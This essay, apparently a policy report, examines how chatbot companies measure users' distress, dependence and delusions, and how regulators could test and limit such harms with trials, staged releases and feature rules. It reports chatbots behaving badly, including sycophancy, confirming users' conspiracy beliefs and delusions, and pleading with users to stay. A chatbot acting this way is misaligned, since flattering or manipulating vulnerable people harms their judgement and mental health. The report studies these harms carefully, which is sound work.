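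OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether the model's replies were desirable, not whether users showed signs of illness. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that the rates in the table are accurate. It is also modest, since kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, would be only 0.42 to 0.54 if the clinicians approved of half the replies.

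Logs can also show how a chatbot responds to people in distress, which is more relevant to a regulator. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide, and by about 80% in those showing emotional reliance. But it doesn't give the rate in actual use before or after the update, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 60% to 21%.

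OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and announces new tests with simulated long conversations, but gives no new rates. OpenAI had already warned that changes to its definitions and methods could make later figures hard to compare with the first ones.

### Rare signs and false alarms

Suppose that 0.15% of users really do show signs of suicidal planning, and that a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, the results would be:

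| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who show the sign | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Users who do not | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| All users | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 11,335 flagged users, 1,350 (12%) are true cases. If the company reported the share of users it had flagged, its figure would be 1.13%, more than seven times the true rate.

A company that knows its classifier's error rates can correct for them:

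true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of true cases caught − false-alarm rate)

The corrected rate here is (0.01134 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 0.15%. But the correction works only if the company knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If it assumed 0.9% instead of 1%, it would report 0.26%, and if it assumed 1.1%, it would report 0.04%.

OpenAI's published rates can't be the raw output of a classifier like this one, which would flag at least 1% of users even if nobody was suicidal. The company must use a far more specific classifier, a second check or a correction. It acknowledges that catching a useful share of rare cases means accepting some false alarms, but its announcement gives no figures for the share caught or the false alarms.

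A second check can remove most of the false cases. If an independent reviewer also caught 90% of true cases and wrongly passed 1% of the others, 1,215 true cases and about 100 false ones would remain. The final group would then be 92% real, but the company would miss 19% of true cases instead of 10%. The check would remove fewer false cases if the second reviewer were a similar language model that made the same mistakes.

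With 900 million users, the classifier in the example would flag about 10 million a week, too many for people to review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. A company can tolerate many false alarms if each one only triggers a message with a crisis line, but far fewer if each one alerts a teenager's parents.

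### Emotional use concentrated in a few people

For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran 25 classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, without anyone reading the text. They first looked for broad themes such as loneliness and dependence. They searched for details, such as whether the chatbot used a pet name, only if they found a broad theme.

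Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations. This group would not be visible in an average across all users. If 1% of users show signs of dependence in half of their conversations and other users never do, the overall rate is 0.5% of conversations. The rate would be the same if every user showed a sign once in 200 conversations, which would be much less worrying. A company should therefore report how the signs are spread across users as well as the overall rate.

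The researchers also followed the heavy users for up to three months. Signs of emotional use mostly stayed level or declined, but they increased in a small group. The researchers could not tell from the logs whether the chatbot or something else in these people's lives caused the increase.

Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples, but a survey gave the results some outside support. Of the 4,076 people who answered it, about 400 also had enough English conversations to analyse, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. The results for heavy voice users don't apply to everyone else, because in an earlier sample most of the signs the classifiers detect were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text.

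Averages are also a weakness of OpenAI's first report on teenagers, published in October 2026. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) gives the average time and adds that fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours without stopping. Even a 1% share would be 10,000 of every million teenage users, and a regulator would most want to know about this group.

OpenAI's report also credits reminders to take a break. According to the Chinese news article *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (凤凰网, 2026), teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations with a reminder. Many might have stopped then anyway. OpenAI could test this by omitting the reminder from a random sample of long conversations.

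### Conversations that weaken users' judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to find out how often it might lead people to false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. An example of the last is a user who asks what to text his girlfriend, sends Claude's answer word for word and returns for the next message.

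"Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage" analyzed a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small language model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, and a larger one rated the risks in the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe". The most common severe risk was that the user's view of reality would be distorted, which appeared in about 1 in 1,300 of all sampled conversations. In some of these, Claude had confirmed a user's belief that they were the target of a conspiracy. In about 1 in 300 conversations, the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis.

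The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it. But false alarms would push the figures up, and the researchers checked the classifiers behind these figures on only a handful of real cases.

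On 50 conversations that one person had rated on seven scales, the main classifier gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would pass it for every rating except "severe".

Fifty conversations are also far too few to measure false alarms. Even if the classifier had raised none, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 6%. A rate of 0.05% in the full sample would be enough to account for two-thirds of the severe cases of reality distortion. The method may also miss real cases. In a separate test, the small model that did the first sorting discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe signs. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

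Trends over time are just as hard to interpret. In more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase could reflect changes in Claude, its users, or the kinds of people who leave ratings. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with these risks, much as participants in the sycophancy experiments preferred flattering replies.

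### Comparing one company with another

OpenAI's main figures count users in a week, while Anthropic's count conversations. Their definitions also differ, so nobody can tell from these figures which company's users are worse off.

Agreeing on a definition and a unit would not be enough. In this invented example, three companies count the same sign among weekly users and report the share their classifiers flag:

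| Company | True rate | True cases caught | False-alarm rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15% | 90% | 1% | 1.13% |
| B | 0.15% | 50% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| C | 0.30% | 50% | 0.05% | 0.20% |

Company A's reported rate is about nine times B's, although their users are equally distressed. It is also more than five times C's, although the sign is twice as common among C's users as among A's. A regulator that penalised high reported rates would therefore penalise A, the company that searched hardest.

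Even accurate rates depend on what people use a product for. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe risks in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of Claude's traffic. A companion app would probably have a higher overall rate than Claude even if it handled each topic equally well. People may also be more likely to disclose suicidal thoughts to a chatbot they trust. The share of bad replies to similar users is therefore a better measure for comparing products than the share of users in distress.

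### What 185 accounts of harm describe

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed accounts from people who believed a chatbot had damaged their own mental health or that of someone close to them. The Human Line Project, a support group, collected the accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. After the researchers removed duplicates and responses with too little detail, 95 accounts from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others remained.

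A pair of clinically experienced raters read each account, and a third rater settled any disagreements. They found descriptions of delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts, most often the belief that the AI was conscious. In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had reportedly confirmed the person's beliefs. Of all the accounts, 57% described isolation, 33% a relationship breaking down, 21% admission to hospital and 17% the loss of a job. Four relatives or others reported a death by suicide.

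The raters agreed only moderately on whether delusions were present (kappa 0.52), because short accounts written afterwards often don't show how firmly someone held a belief. They agreed less on whether this was the person's first mental illness (kappa 0.35).

Differences between the forms also affect the results. The form for relatives and others had no question about earlier psychiatric diagnoses, and only 9% of their accounts mentioned one, compared with 55% of users' accounts. The combined figure of 32% therefore probably understates how common prior illness was. The same form included a direct question about isolation, which may partly explain why 84% of the accounts by relatives and others mentioned it, compared with 31% of users' accounts.

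The accounts cannot show how common such harm is, because nobody knows how many people had similar experiences and did not report them. ChatGPT appears in 68% of the accounts, but it is also the most widely used chatbot. The accounts also cannot show that chatbots caused the illnesses. Some people may have begun talking to a chatbot all night because they were already becoming manic.

Most of the reported harms with a known date began between April and September 2025. This timing is consistent with an effect from two changes to ChatGPT in April, an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable and the addition of memory across conversations. But the form opened in August, when recent events were fresh in people's minds, and Morrin and colleagues note that growing use could also explain the pattern.

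Reports of harm are useful even though they don't show how often harm occurs. They describe job losses and hospital admissions that a chat log might never mention, and they are a reason to investigate long conversations in which a chatbot keeps confirming a user's grandiose beliefs.

### Lessons from medicines, and from health records

Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects of medicines to a regulator without proving that the medicine caused them. Such reports can reveal dangers that trials were too small to find. In 1999, 15 reports of bowel obstruction in infants who had received a new rotavirus vaccine led US health officials to suspend its use. Later studies compared vaccinated infants with others and estimated the risk at about 1 in 10,000.

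Drug regulators often lack a reliable count of the people who took a medicine, so they look for unusual patterns in the reports of side effects. The same method could be applied to chatbots. Suppose 40 of 200 reports about one chatbot mention delusions (20%), compared with 50 of 1,000 reports about all other chatbots (5%). The fourfold difference is worth investigating, but it does not mean that the first chatbot's users face four times the risk. A newspaper story linking that chatbot to delusions could produce it by prompting more people to report them.

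*Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2025), an opinion article in Psychiatric Times, calls for continuous monitoring of chatbots, modeled on drug regulation. Its list of harms combines news stories, lawsuits and stress tests by researchers posing as vulnerable users, so counting the entries would be meaningless. A standard form would make reports more useful by recording the product, model version, date, length of use and whether memory was on, with a transcript if the user agrees.

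Chatbot regulators could have better data on use than drug regulators do. Pharmacies know how many packs they sell but not whether people take the pills, whereas a chatbot company knows how many accounts used each version and for how long. If the company disclosed these numbers, officials could calculate reports of harm per million users, though they still wouldn't know what share of harms people report.

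Health records avoid some of this self-selection, because doctors write notes whether or not a patient wants to complain. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They identified 38 patients whose use appeared to have had harmful consequences, such as stronger delusions. These figures don't give the rate of harm among chatbot users, because the records don't show how many patients used chatbots, and a doctor who never asked would have had nothing to write down. Hospitals could collect better data by asking every new patient the same questions about chatbot use. Researchers could then compare chatbot use among people admitted with a first psychosis and similar people admitted for other reasons, though early symptoms might still have led some of the psychosis patients to use chatbots.

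### What outsiders need to check the figures

Outsiders can learn some things by posing as users. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested OpenAI's promise to alert parents to dangerous chats. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating from more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alerts arrived. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active and that most of the tests had probably ended before then. According to 凤凰网, the testers said some accounts had been linked for long enough. The testers could not see OpenAI's logs, which would show when alerts became active for each account and what the classifier flagged.

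To check a reported rate, an auditor would first need every company to use the same definition, with examples of borderline cases, and the same unit and period. This is feasible, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published instructions for the classifiers in their research. A regulator could require every company to run the same instructions on the same version of a model.

Next, the auditor would need samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations. Clinicians could estimate the share of false alarms quite well by reading 500 flagged conversations. Missed cases are harder to find. In the earlier example, the classifier missed 150 people among 988,665, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would include only one or two of them. The auditor should instead sample more heavily from conversations that the classifier almost flagged, then adjust the estimate for the oversampling.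 The auditor could also test the classifier on conversations that clinicians have written to include known signs.

All of this requires someone to read very private conversations. Sharma and colleagues avoided this in their main analysis by having models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. This protects users, but outsiders can't check the summaries without the original conversations, and the researchers noticed that the summaries were not always faithful. As a compromise, approved clinicians could read a small sample on a secure system, with names removed, and take away only their ratings. A detailed life story can identify someone even without a name, so users should be able to refuse. The auditor would then have to check whether those who refuse differ from the rest.

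### A limited release as a late test

Before fully launching a new version, a company can release it to a small, random group of users and compare their logs with those of users who still have the old one. It would do this only after the new version had passed tests with simulated users, and would start with adults. The same classifier would run on both groups' logs for several weeks, and clinicians who didn't know which version they were reading would check a sample. If bad replies or signs of dependence rose beyond a limit set in advance, the company would withdraw the new version.

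This comparison is more trustworthy than a single rate, because a classifier that raises too many false alarms will usually do so in both groups. The new version's style could still cause classification errors, for instance if the chatbot used more affectionate language and the classifier counted it as dependence in the user.

False alarms also make real differences harder to detect. Suppose a new version raises the share of users with a sign from 0.15% to 0.18%. With a perfect classifier, a company would need about 290,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With the classifier from the earlier example, it would need about 2.5 million in each group. ChatGPT could reach that number with less than 1% of its users in each group, but a companion app with 200,000 users could not. Smaller companies could instead compare the rate of bad replies to distressed users,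 since that rate is higher than the share of all users with a sign.

A new product has no earlier version to compare it with, and a few weeks of logs cannot show whether someone loses friends over the following year. Phang and colleagues also argue that companies should tell users about any experiment on their emotional wellbeing and let them choose whether to join. People who agree may be less vulnerable than those who don't, so the company should keep monitoring as it extends the release to everyone else.

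## Turning a score into a pass or a fail

A company that tries a new version on a small group of users has to decide in advance how much harm would make it withdraw the version. Any pass-or-fail rule needs a similar limit. For example, a regulator might write: "After four weeks, users of the new version aged 13 to 17 must not be more than 0.1 SD worse off in emotional health than users of the current version, in a trial run by an independent laboratory." This rule specifies an outcome to judge (the endpoint), a comparison, a margin of harm, a group to protect and a tester. Changing any one of these can change whether the same product passes.

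### Ruling out harm above a limit

An ordinary trial tests for a difference between two groups, so a company that hopes to find none has a reason to run a small trial. A non-inferiority trial removes this incentive by testing whether the data rule out harm larger than a set margin. The researchers fix the margin before the trial, then calculate the difference between the groups and its 95% confidence interval. The product passes only if the whole interval is on the safe side of the margin.

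The European Medicines Agency (EMA) applies this rule when a company wants to show that a new drug is not unacceptably worse than an existing one. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) covers using such trials to show that a drug works. A newer draft guideline from the EMA also covers comparisons of risk, which is closer to what a chatbot regulator needs.

The table applies a margin of 0.1 SD to two results from the British trial by Kirk and colleagues and to an invented trial with 100 people in each group. Negative numbers mean worse emotional health.

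| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm chatbot against cold | 0.00 SD | −0.05 to 0.05 | Pass |
| Personal conversations against political ones | −0.06 SD | −0.11 to −0.01 | Fail |
| Invented small trial | 0.00 SD | −0.28 to 0.28 | Fail |

The small trial found no difference, but it fails because it can't rule out harm of up to 0.28 SD. Failing therefore doesn't prove that a product is harmful. Personal conversations fail by only 0.01 SD. They would pass with a margin of 0.12 SD, even though the difference is statistically significant, because a margin permits some harm.

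A carelessly run trial can help a harmful product pass. If half of the people assigned to a harmful chatbot never open it, the average harm in their group will be about half as large as it would be if everyone used it. A company should therefore have to show that its trial could have detected harm. In the British trial, participants clearly responded to the difference between the warm and cold versions, so the result for emotional health can't be dismissed by saying that nobody noticed that difference.

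### The same trial with a different endpoint

Sadness at parting was 6.04 points higher with the warm versions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The SD on such a scale is largest, at about 50 points, when half of the people answer 0 and the other half answer 100. A margin of 0.1 SD would therefore be at most about 5 points, so the warm chatbot would fail however the answers were spread.

A regulator could set the limit in points instead. The chatbot would fail a limit of 5 points. It would pass a limit of 10, because a p-value below 0.001 implies that the upper end of the 95% interval is below 9.7. So with the same trial results, the warm chatbot could pass or fail depending on whether the rule covers emotional health or sadness at parting, and on the limit.

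Emotional health is the better endpoint for a law against psychological harm, though four weeks may be too short to detect a change. Sadness at parting is closer to the KIDS Act's concern with dependency, but a limit on it would penalize any product people value.

### Margin, comparison, group and tester

The EMA requires companies to justify a margin on clinical and statistical grounds, and says that no single rule fits every case. A regulator can judge a margin by estimating how many more people would cross a clinical cut-off if scores worsened by that amount. If 10% of users are already above the cut-off for depression, a worsening of 0.1 SD for everyone would add about 19,000 people per million users. A regulator that finds this unacceptable needs a smaller margin, which requires a larger and more expensive trial. For an 80% chance of passing, a trial of a harmless product needs about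 1,570 people per group with a margin of 0.1 SD and about 6,300 with a margin of 0.05 SD, before any adjustment for starting scores.

A margin for the average also permits severe harm to a few people. To prevent this, a regulator could also limit how many users get much worse, for example by allowing at most one more person in 100 than in the comparison group to have their depression score rise by at least 6 points. If 5% of the comparison group get that much worse, a trial would need about 7,500 people per group to test this limit.

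Comparing each update with the previous version allows harm to accumulate. Ten updates that are each 0.05 SD worse than the last could all pass a margin of 0.1 SD, leaving users half an SD worse off. A fixed baseline is safer, and CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends one for usability scores of mental health tools. Comparing a product with a rival can also miss harm, because both may be harmful. Comparing its users with people who don't use a chatbot avoids this problem.

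The average can also hide harm to the group that a law is meant to protect. If 13-year-olds make up 5% of participants and each one's score falls by 0.5 SD while nobody else's changes, the average falls by only 0.025 SD. A regulator that wants to protect 13-year-olds has to test them separately, with as many participants as a separate trial would need.

Whoever runs the trial should register it in advance, so that a company can't run several trials and report only the best. A product whose true harm is exactly at the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing a single trial, but a 12% chance of passing at least one of five. Independent testers can avoid this problem, but they still depend on companies for evidence about long-term use. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaigning organisation, argues that outside experts can't verify companies' safety claims without records of conversations over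 weeks and months.

### When an early score can stand in for later harm

Because lasting harm takes months to appear, a regulator might use a dependence score as a surrogate endpoint. Before trusting a surrogate, drug regulators look for a plausible mechanism as well as a correlation, and for trials in which treatments that improve the surrogate also improve patients' health.

The amount of HIV in the blood, called viral load, met this standard. Trials of different drugs showed that patients whose viral load fell were less likely to develop AIDS or die. Regulators could then approve new HIV drugs based on viral load, without waiting for enough patients to become ill.

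Improving a surrogate can do harm even when the surrogate predicts the outcome. People with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial took about 1,500 patients in whom one of two such drugs had suppressed the extra beats and randomly assigned them to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. The drugs made death more likely. Over an average of ten months, 63 patients taking them died, compared with 26 taking a placebo.

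The evidence for every dependence score is far weaker than the evidence for viral load. Most studies of these scales questioned people only once, and the intensity of use among Character.AI users did little to predict their wellbeing a year later. In one direct comparison, the British trial found that warmth raised sadness at parting without changing emotional health. Kirk and colleagues also found that sadder participants were more likely to want AI companionship in future, but that is another sign of attachment, not of illness. To validate a score, researchers would need to run several trials, each following people for about a year, and find that the versions that raised dependence most also did the most harm.

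The FDA sometimes approves drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate measure that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and normally requires the company to confirm the benefit afterwards. A chatbot regulator could provisionally accept a dependence score on similar terms.

Lawmakers could also treat dependence as a harm in its own right, as the KIDS Act seems to. A score would then not need to predict depression, but it would still need to identify people who have lost control of their use. None of the scales has a cut-off that researchers have validated for this purpose.

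### Approval before release, and recall

In *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, Bernstein (2026) argues that companies should have to prove companion chatbots safe before selling them, as drug companies do. Her best argument is that a company that makes its companion less engaging loses users to rivals, so only a rule that binds every company will make safety affordable. Without such a rule, she writes, all users serve as test subjects.

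Bernstein wants companies to show before launch that a product stays within guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. Scripted conversations can test many of the guardrails. Excessive use is harder to test, because there is no agreed limit and participants in trials use chatbots for only a few minutes a day. Displacement of relationships takes months to detect, so a company could meet that requirement before launch only if the regulator accepted a surrogate measure.

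Bernstein's case for recall is stronger, because recall can draw on logs and reports from real use. A company can change a chatbot remotely, much as carmakers now fix some defects with a software update. She would make reporting mandatory, possibly including how many hours people spend with a companion. She answers the objection that this is too burdensome by arguing that companies already collect such data for their own purposes.

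She also points out that a refusal need not be final. More than a third of drug applications to the FDA receive a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval. She describes proposals to bar minors from companion chatbots as recalls rather than bans, because a redesigned product could return.

A drug company that receives such a letter usually knows what evidence to supply, but a chatbot company would have to show that its product doesn't disrupt children's social development, and there is no accepted test for that. Unless the regulator said what evidence would be enough, the recall could last for years and amount to a ban.

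### Transparency and targeted safeguards

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) warns that nearly 100 state bills on chatbots could create a patchwork of rules that burdens companies without protecting children. She recommends narrower measures: parental controls, a setting that lets parents mark a device as a child's, procedures for conversations about suicide, and more research. She opposes bans for all minors, time limits, and what she calls the "addiction" narrative.

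Ambrose's complaint that many bills define harm vaguely is fair, given how differently researchers define dependence. The safeguard for suicidal children is also among the easiest to test before release. But she advises lawmakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy", although it is one of the few chatbot behaviours that randomised experiments have found to affect people.

Children often hide this kind of use, which weakens parental controls in practice. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein, who surveyed more than 2,000 pupils at American middle schools, says they use chatbots "for reasons they would not share with their parents and teachers", according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026). A parent can still set a time limit without knowing what a child talks about. Finding out whether such limits or stricter rules reduce harm would take trials.

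### Rules about features

A regulator could also restrict harmful features without measuring their effects on each product's users. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) draws on interviews by the research institute Data & Society. Users generally knew they were talking to a machine and found comfort in it anyway, so Oduro doubts that reminding them of this will do much on its own. She would ban chatbots from simulating a human presence or encouraging users to isolate themselves, and would restrict designs that discourage people from leaving. These rules would protect adults as well as children.

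This approach is fast because counting a chatbot's pleas to stay requires neither a year of follow-up nor a validated dependence scale. Other parts of the proposal are less precise. For example, Oduro would restrict "prolonged emotional looping", but two testers could easily disagree about when a long conversation about grief becomes a loop.

Rules about features still need a limit, because no test can show that a language model will never produce a certain reply. An official would have to decide whether a chatbot may plead in one of every 1,000 farewells. The rules also assume that the feature causes harm, which can be wrong or too simple. In the British trial, reducing warmth from the highest level to a moderate one would have increased attachment, and removing memory had little effect. Researchers should therefore test a feature in people before a regulator restricts it, unless users would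 lose almost nothing from the restriction, which is true of a ban on pleading but not of a ban on warmth.

Oduro also wants companies to report how often their crisis detectors raise false alarms and miss real cases, and how long it takes to hand a user over to human help. These figures would make the number of crisis referrals much easier to interpret.

### What lonely users could lose

Strict rules could take away support that some people value. Oduro reports that users often turn to chatbots when they are alone and want to talk about shame, grief or anxiety they feel unable to share elsewhere. Bernstein cites a study in which 3% of participants said Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. That study had no comparison group to show what would have happened without Replika, but a regulator that acts on similar accounts of harm can't ignore these accounts of benefit.

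*Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that, in a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school pupils in England, 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support. Nearly all of them also sought help elsewhere, so few would be left with nothing if chatbots stopped offering it. But about two-thirds still wanted more support, so the loss could matter to many of them.

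Some experimental evidence also suggests a benefit. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a randomised trial, designed for 220 adults, of a single session with a chatbot that helps people rethink their beliefs about a breakup. It reports a sustained reduction in distress. The control group only filled in questionnaires, so the trial doesn't show that the chatbot is better than a friend or a diary. The trial also tested a brief exercise rather than a companion that people return to every night. A rule against all emotional conversations would ban such an exercise, but a rule against pleading or simulated romance could allow it.

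When regulators order a feature removed, they could also measure what users lose. If the company removed it from a random half of its adult users two months before the other half, researchers could see whether any extra loneliness in the first group faded, as withdrawal should, or persisted because users had lost something they needed. Staggering the removal wouldn't be acceptable for a feature that puts people in immediate danger, which the company should remove from everyone at once.

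### Testing in stages

A staged scheme would start with cheap tests and involve more people only as evidence of safety grew. The time and cost of the trial in this example are estimates for two groups of 1,570 adults, each of whom would spend five hours on it over a month and be paid $15 an hour.

| Stage | What would stop the release | Time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted tests with simulated users | Too many dangerous replies or pleas to stay | Days | A few thousand dollars, plus clinicians to check the judge |
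| Short trial with adults | The data do not rule out harm above the margin | About three months | About $235,000 in payments to participants |
| Limited release with monitoring | Bad replies or signs of harm rise past a set limit | Several weeks | Analysis of logs, and clinicians to read samples |

Each stage makes up for a weakness in the one before. Simulated users can't become attached, and people in a trial may not behave as they do in private. Children would take part only in the limited release, after adults had used the product without apparent harm, and the company would have to monitor them separately.

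The scheme would also block some harmless products. With groups of this size, a harmless chatbot has an 80% chance of passing on one endpoint. If the rule has three endpoints whose results are independent, the chance of passing all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. Raising the chance for each endpoint to 95% would take about 2,600 people per group, and the chatbot would then pass all three 86% of the time. A regulator that adds endpoints to make the rule safer must therefore require larger trials or refuse more harmless products.

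Delaying an update can also cause harm. If the update makes a chatbot better at recognising suicidal users, a trial would leave people with the worse version for three months. Such fixes should need only the scripted tests before release and monitoring afterwards. A full trial makes more sense for new features that could change how people relate to the product, such as a voice that expresses affection.

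A large developer could easily afford $235,000, but the maker of a small companion app might not be able to. Exempting small companies would leave their users unprotected. Several companies could instead share the cost of one trial of a feature they all use, as long as the feature works in much the same way in each product.

### Attempts at common standards

Companies can share trials only if regulators and researchers agree on what to measure. So far they have mostly agreed on research topics rather than measures. *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (AI Psychological Research Coalition, 2026) describes a meeting of psychologists and civil society leaders at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October 2026. According to SmarterArticles, they chose seven areas for urgent research, including mental illness, dependency, relationships and child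 development. They also planned shared research infrastructure and a regularly updated literature review. Policy, legal and public health organisations promised to work with academic psychologists on frameworks for safety testing.

These plans for a standard don't yet include an endpoint or margin. The coalition also combines research with campaigning. Its supporters include the Center for Humane Technology and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, which lists informing public policy among the coalition's aims. A company that failed a test based on the coalition's future measures would probably allege bias, even if the measures were sound. Publishing the validation data and inviting sceptics to help design the tests would make them easier to defend.

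Health organisations are making similar proposals. A workshop for the World Health Organization in January 2026 recommended that impact assessments of AI systems cover mental health and that researchers track long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence. It also recommended that responses cover all generative AI, not only products sold for mental health. A position paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in July called for standardised safety testing of AI in mental health care.

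One obstacle is that nobody knows how common many of the harms are. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review, published in August, that catalogued 22 types of chatbot harm from 119 papers. The reviewers found that it remains unclear how often sycophancy occurs and how it affects users. Without such figures, a regulator can't tell whether a limit of one bad reply in 1,000 is strict or lax.

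MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* presents more than 800 metrics of psychological, physical and social effects, which an automated judge scores in simulated conversations. This breadth is useful for finding problems but unsuitable for deciding whether a model passes. If a harmless model had a 5% chance of failing each of 800 metrics, it would fail about 40 of them. A company free to choose among the metrics could also present only those on which a harmful model did well. A common standard would have to name a few metrics, and set a limit for each, before anyone ran the test.
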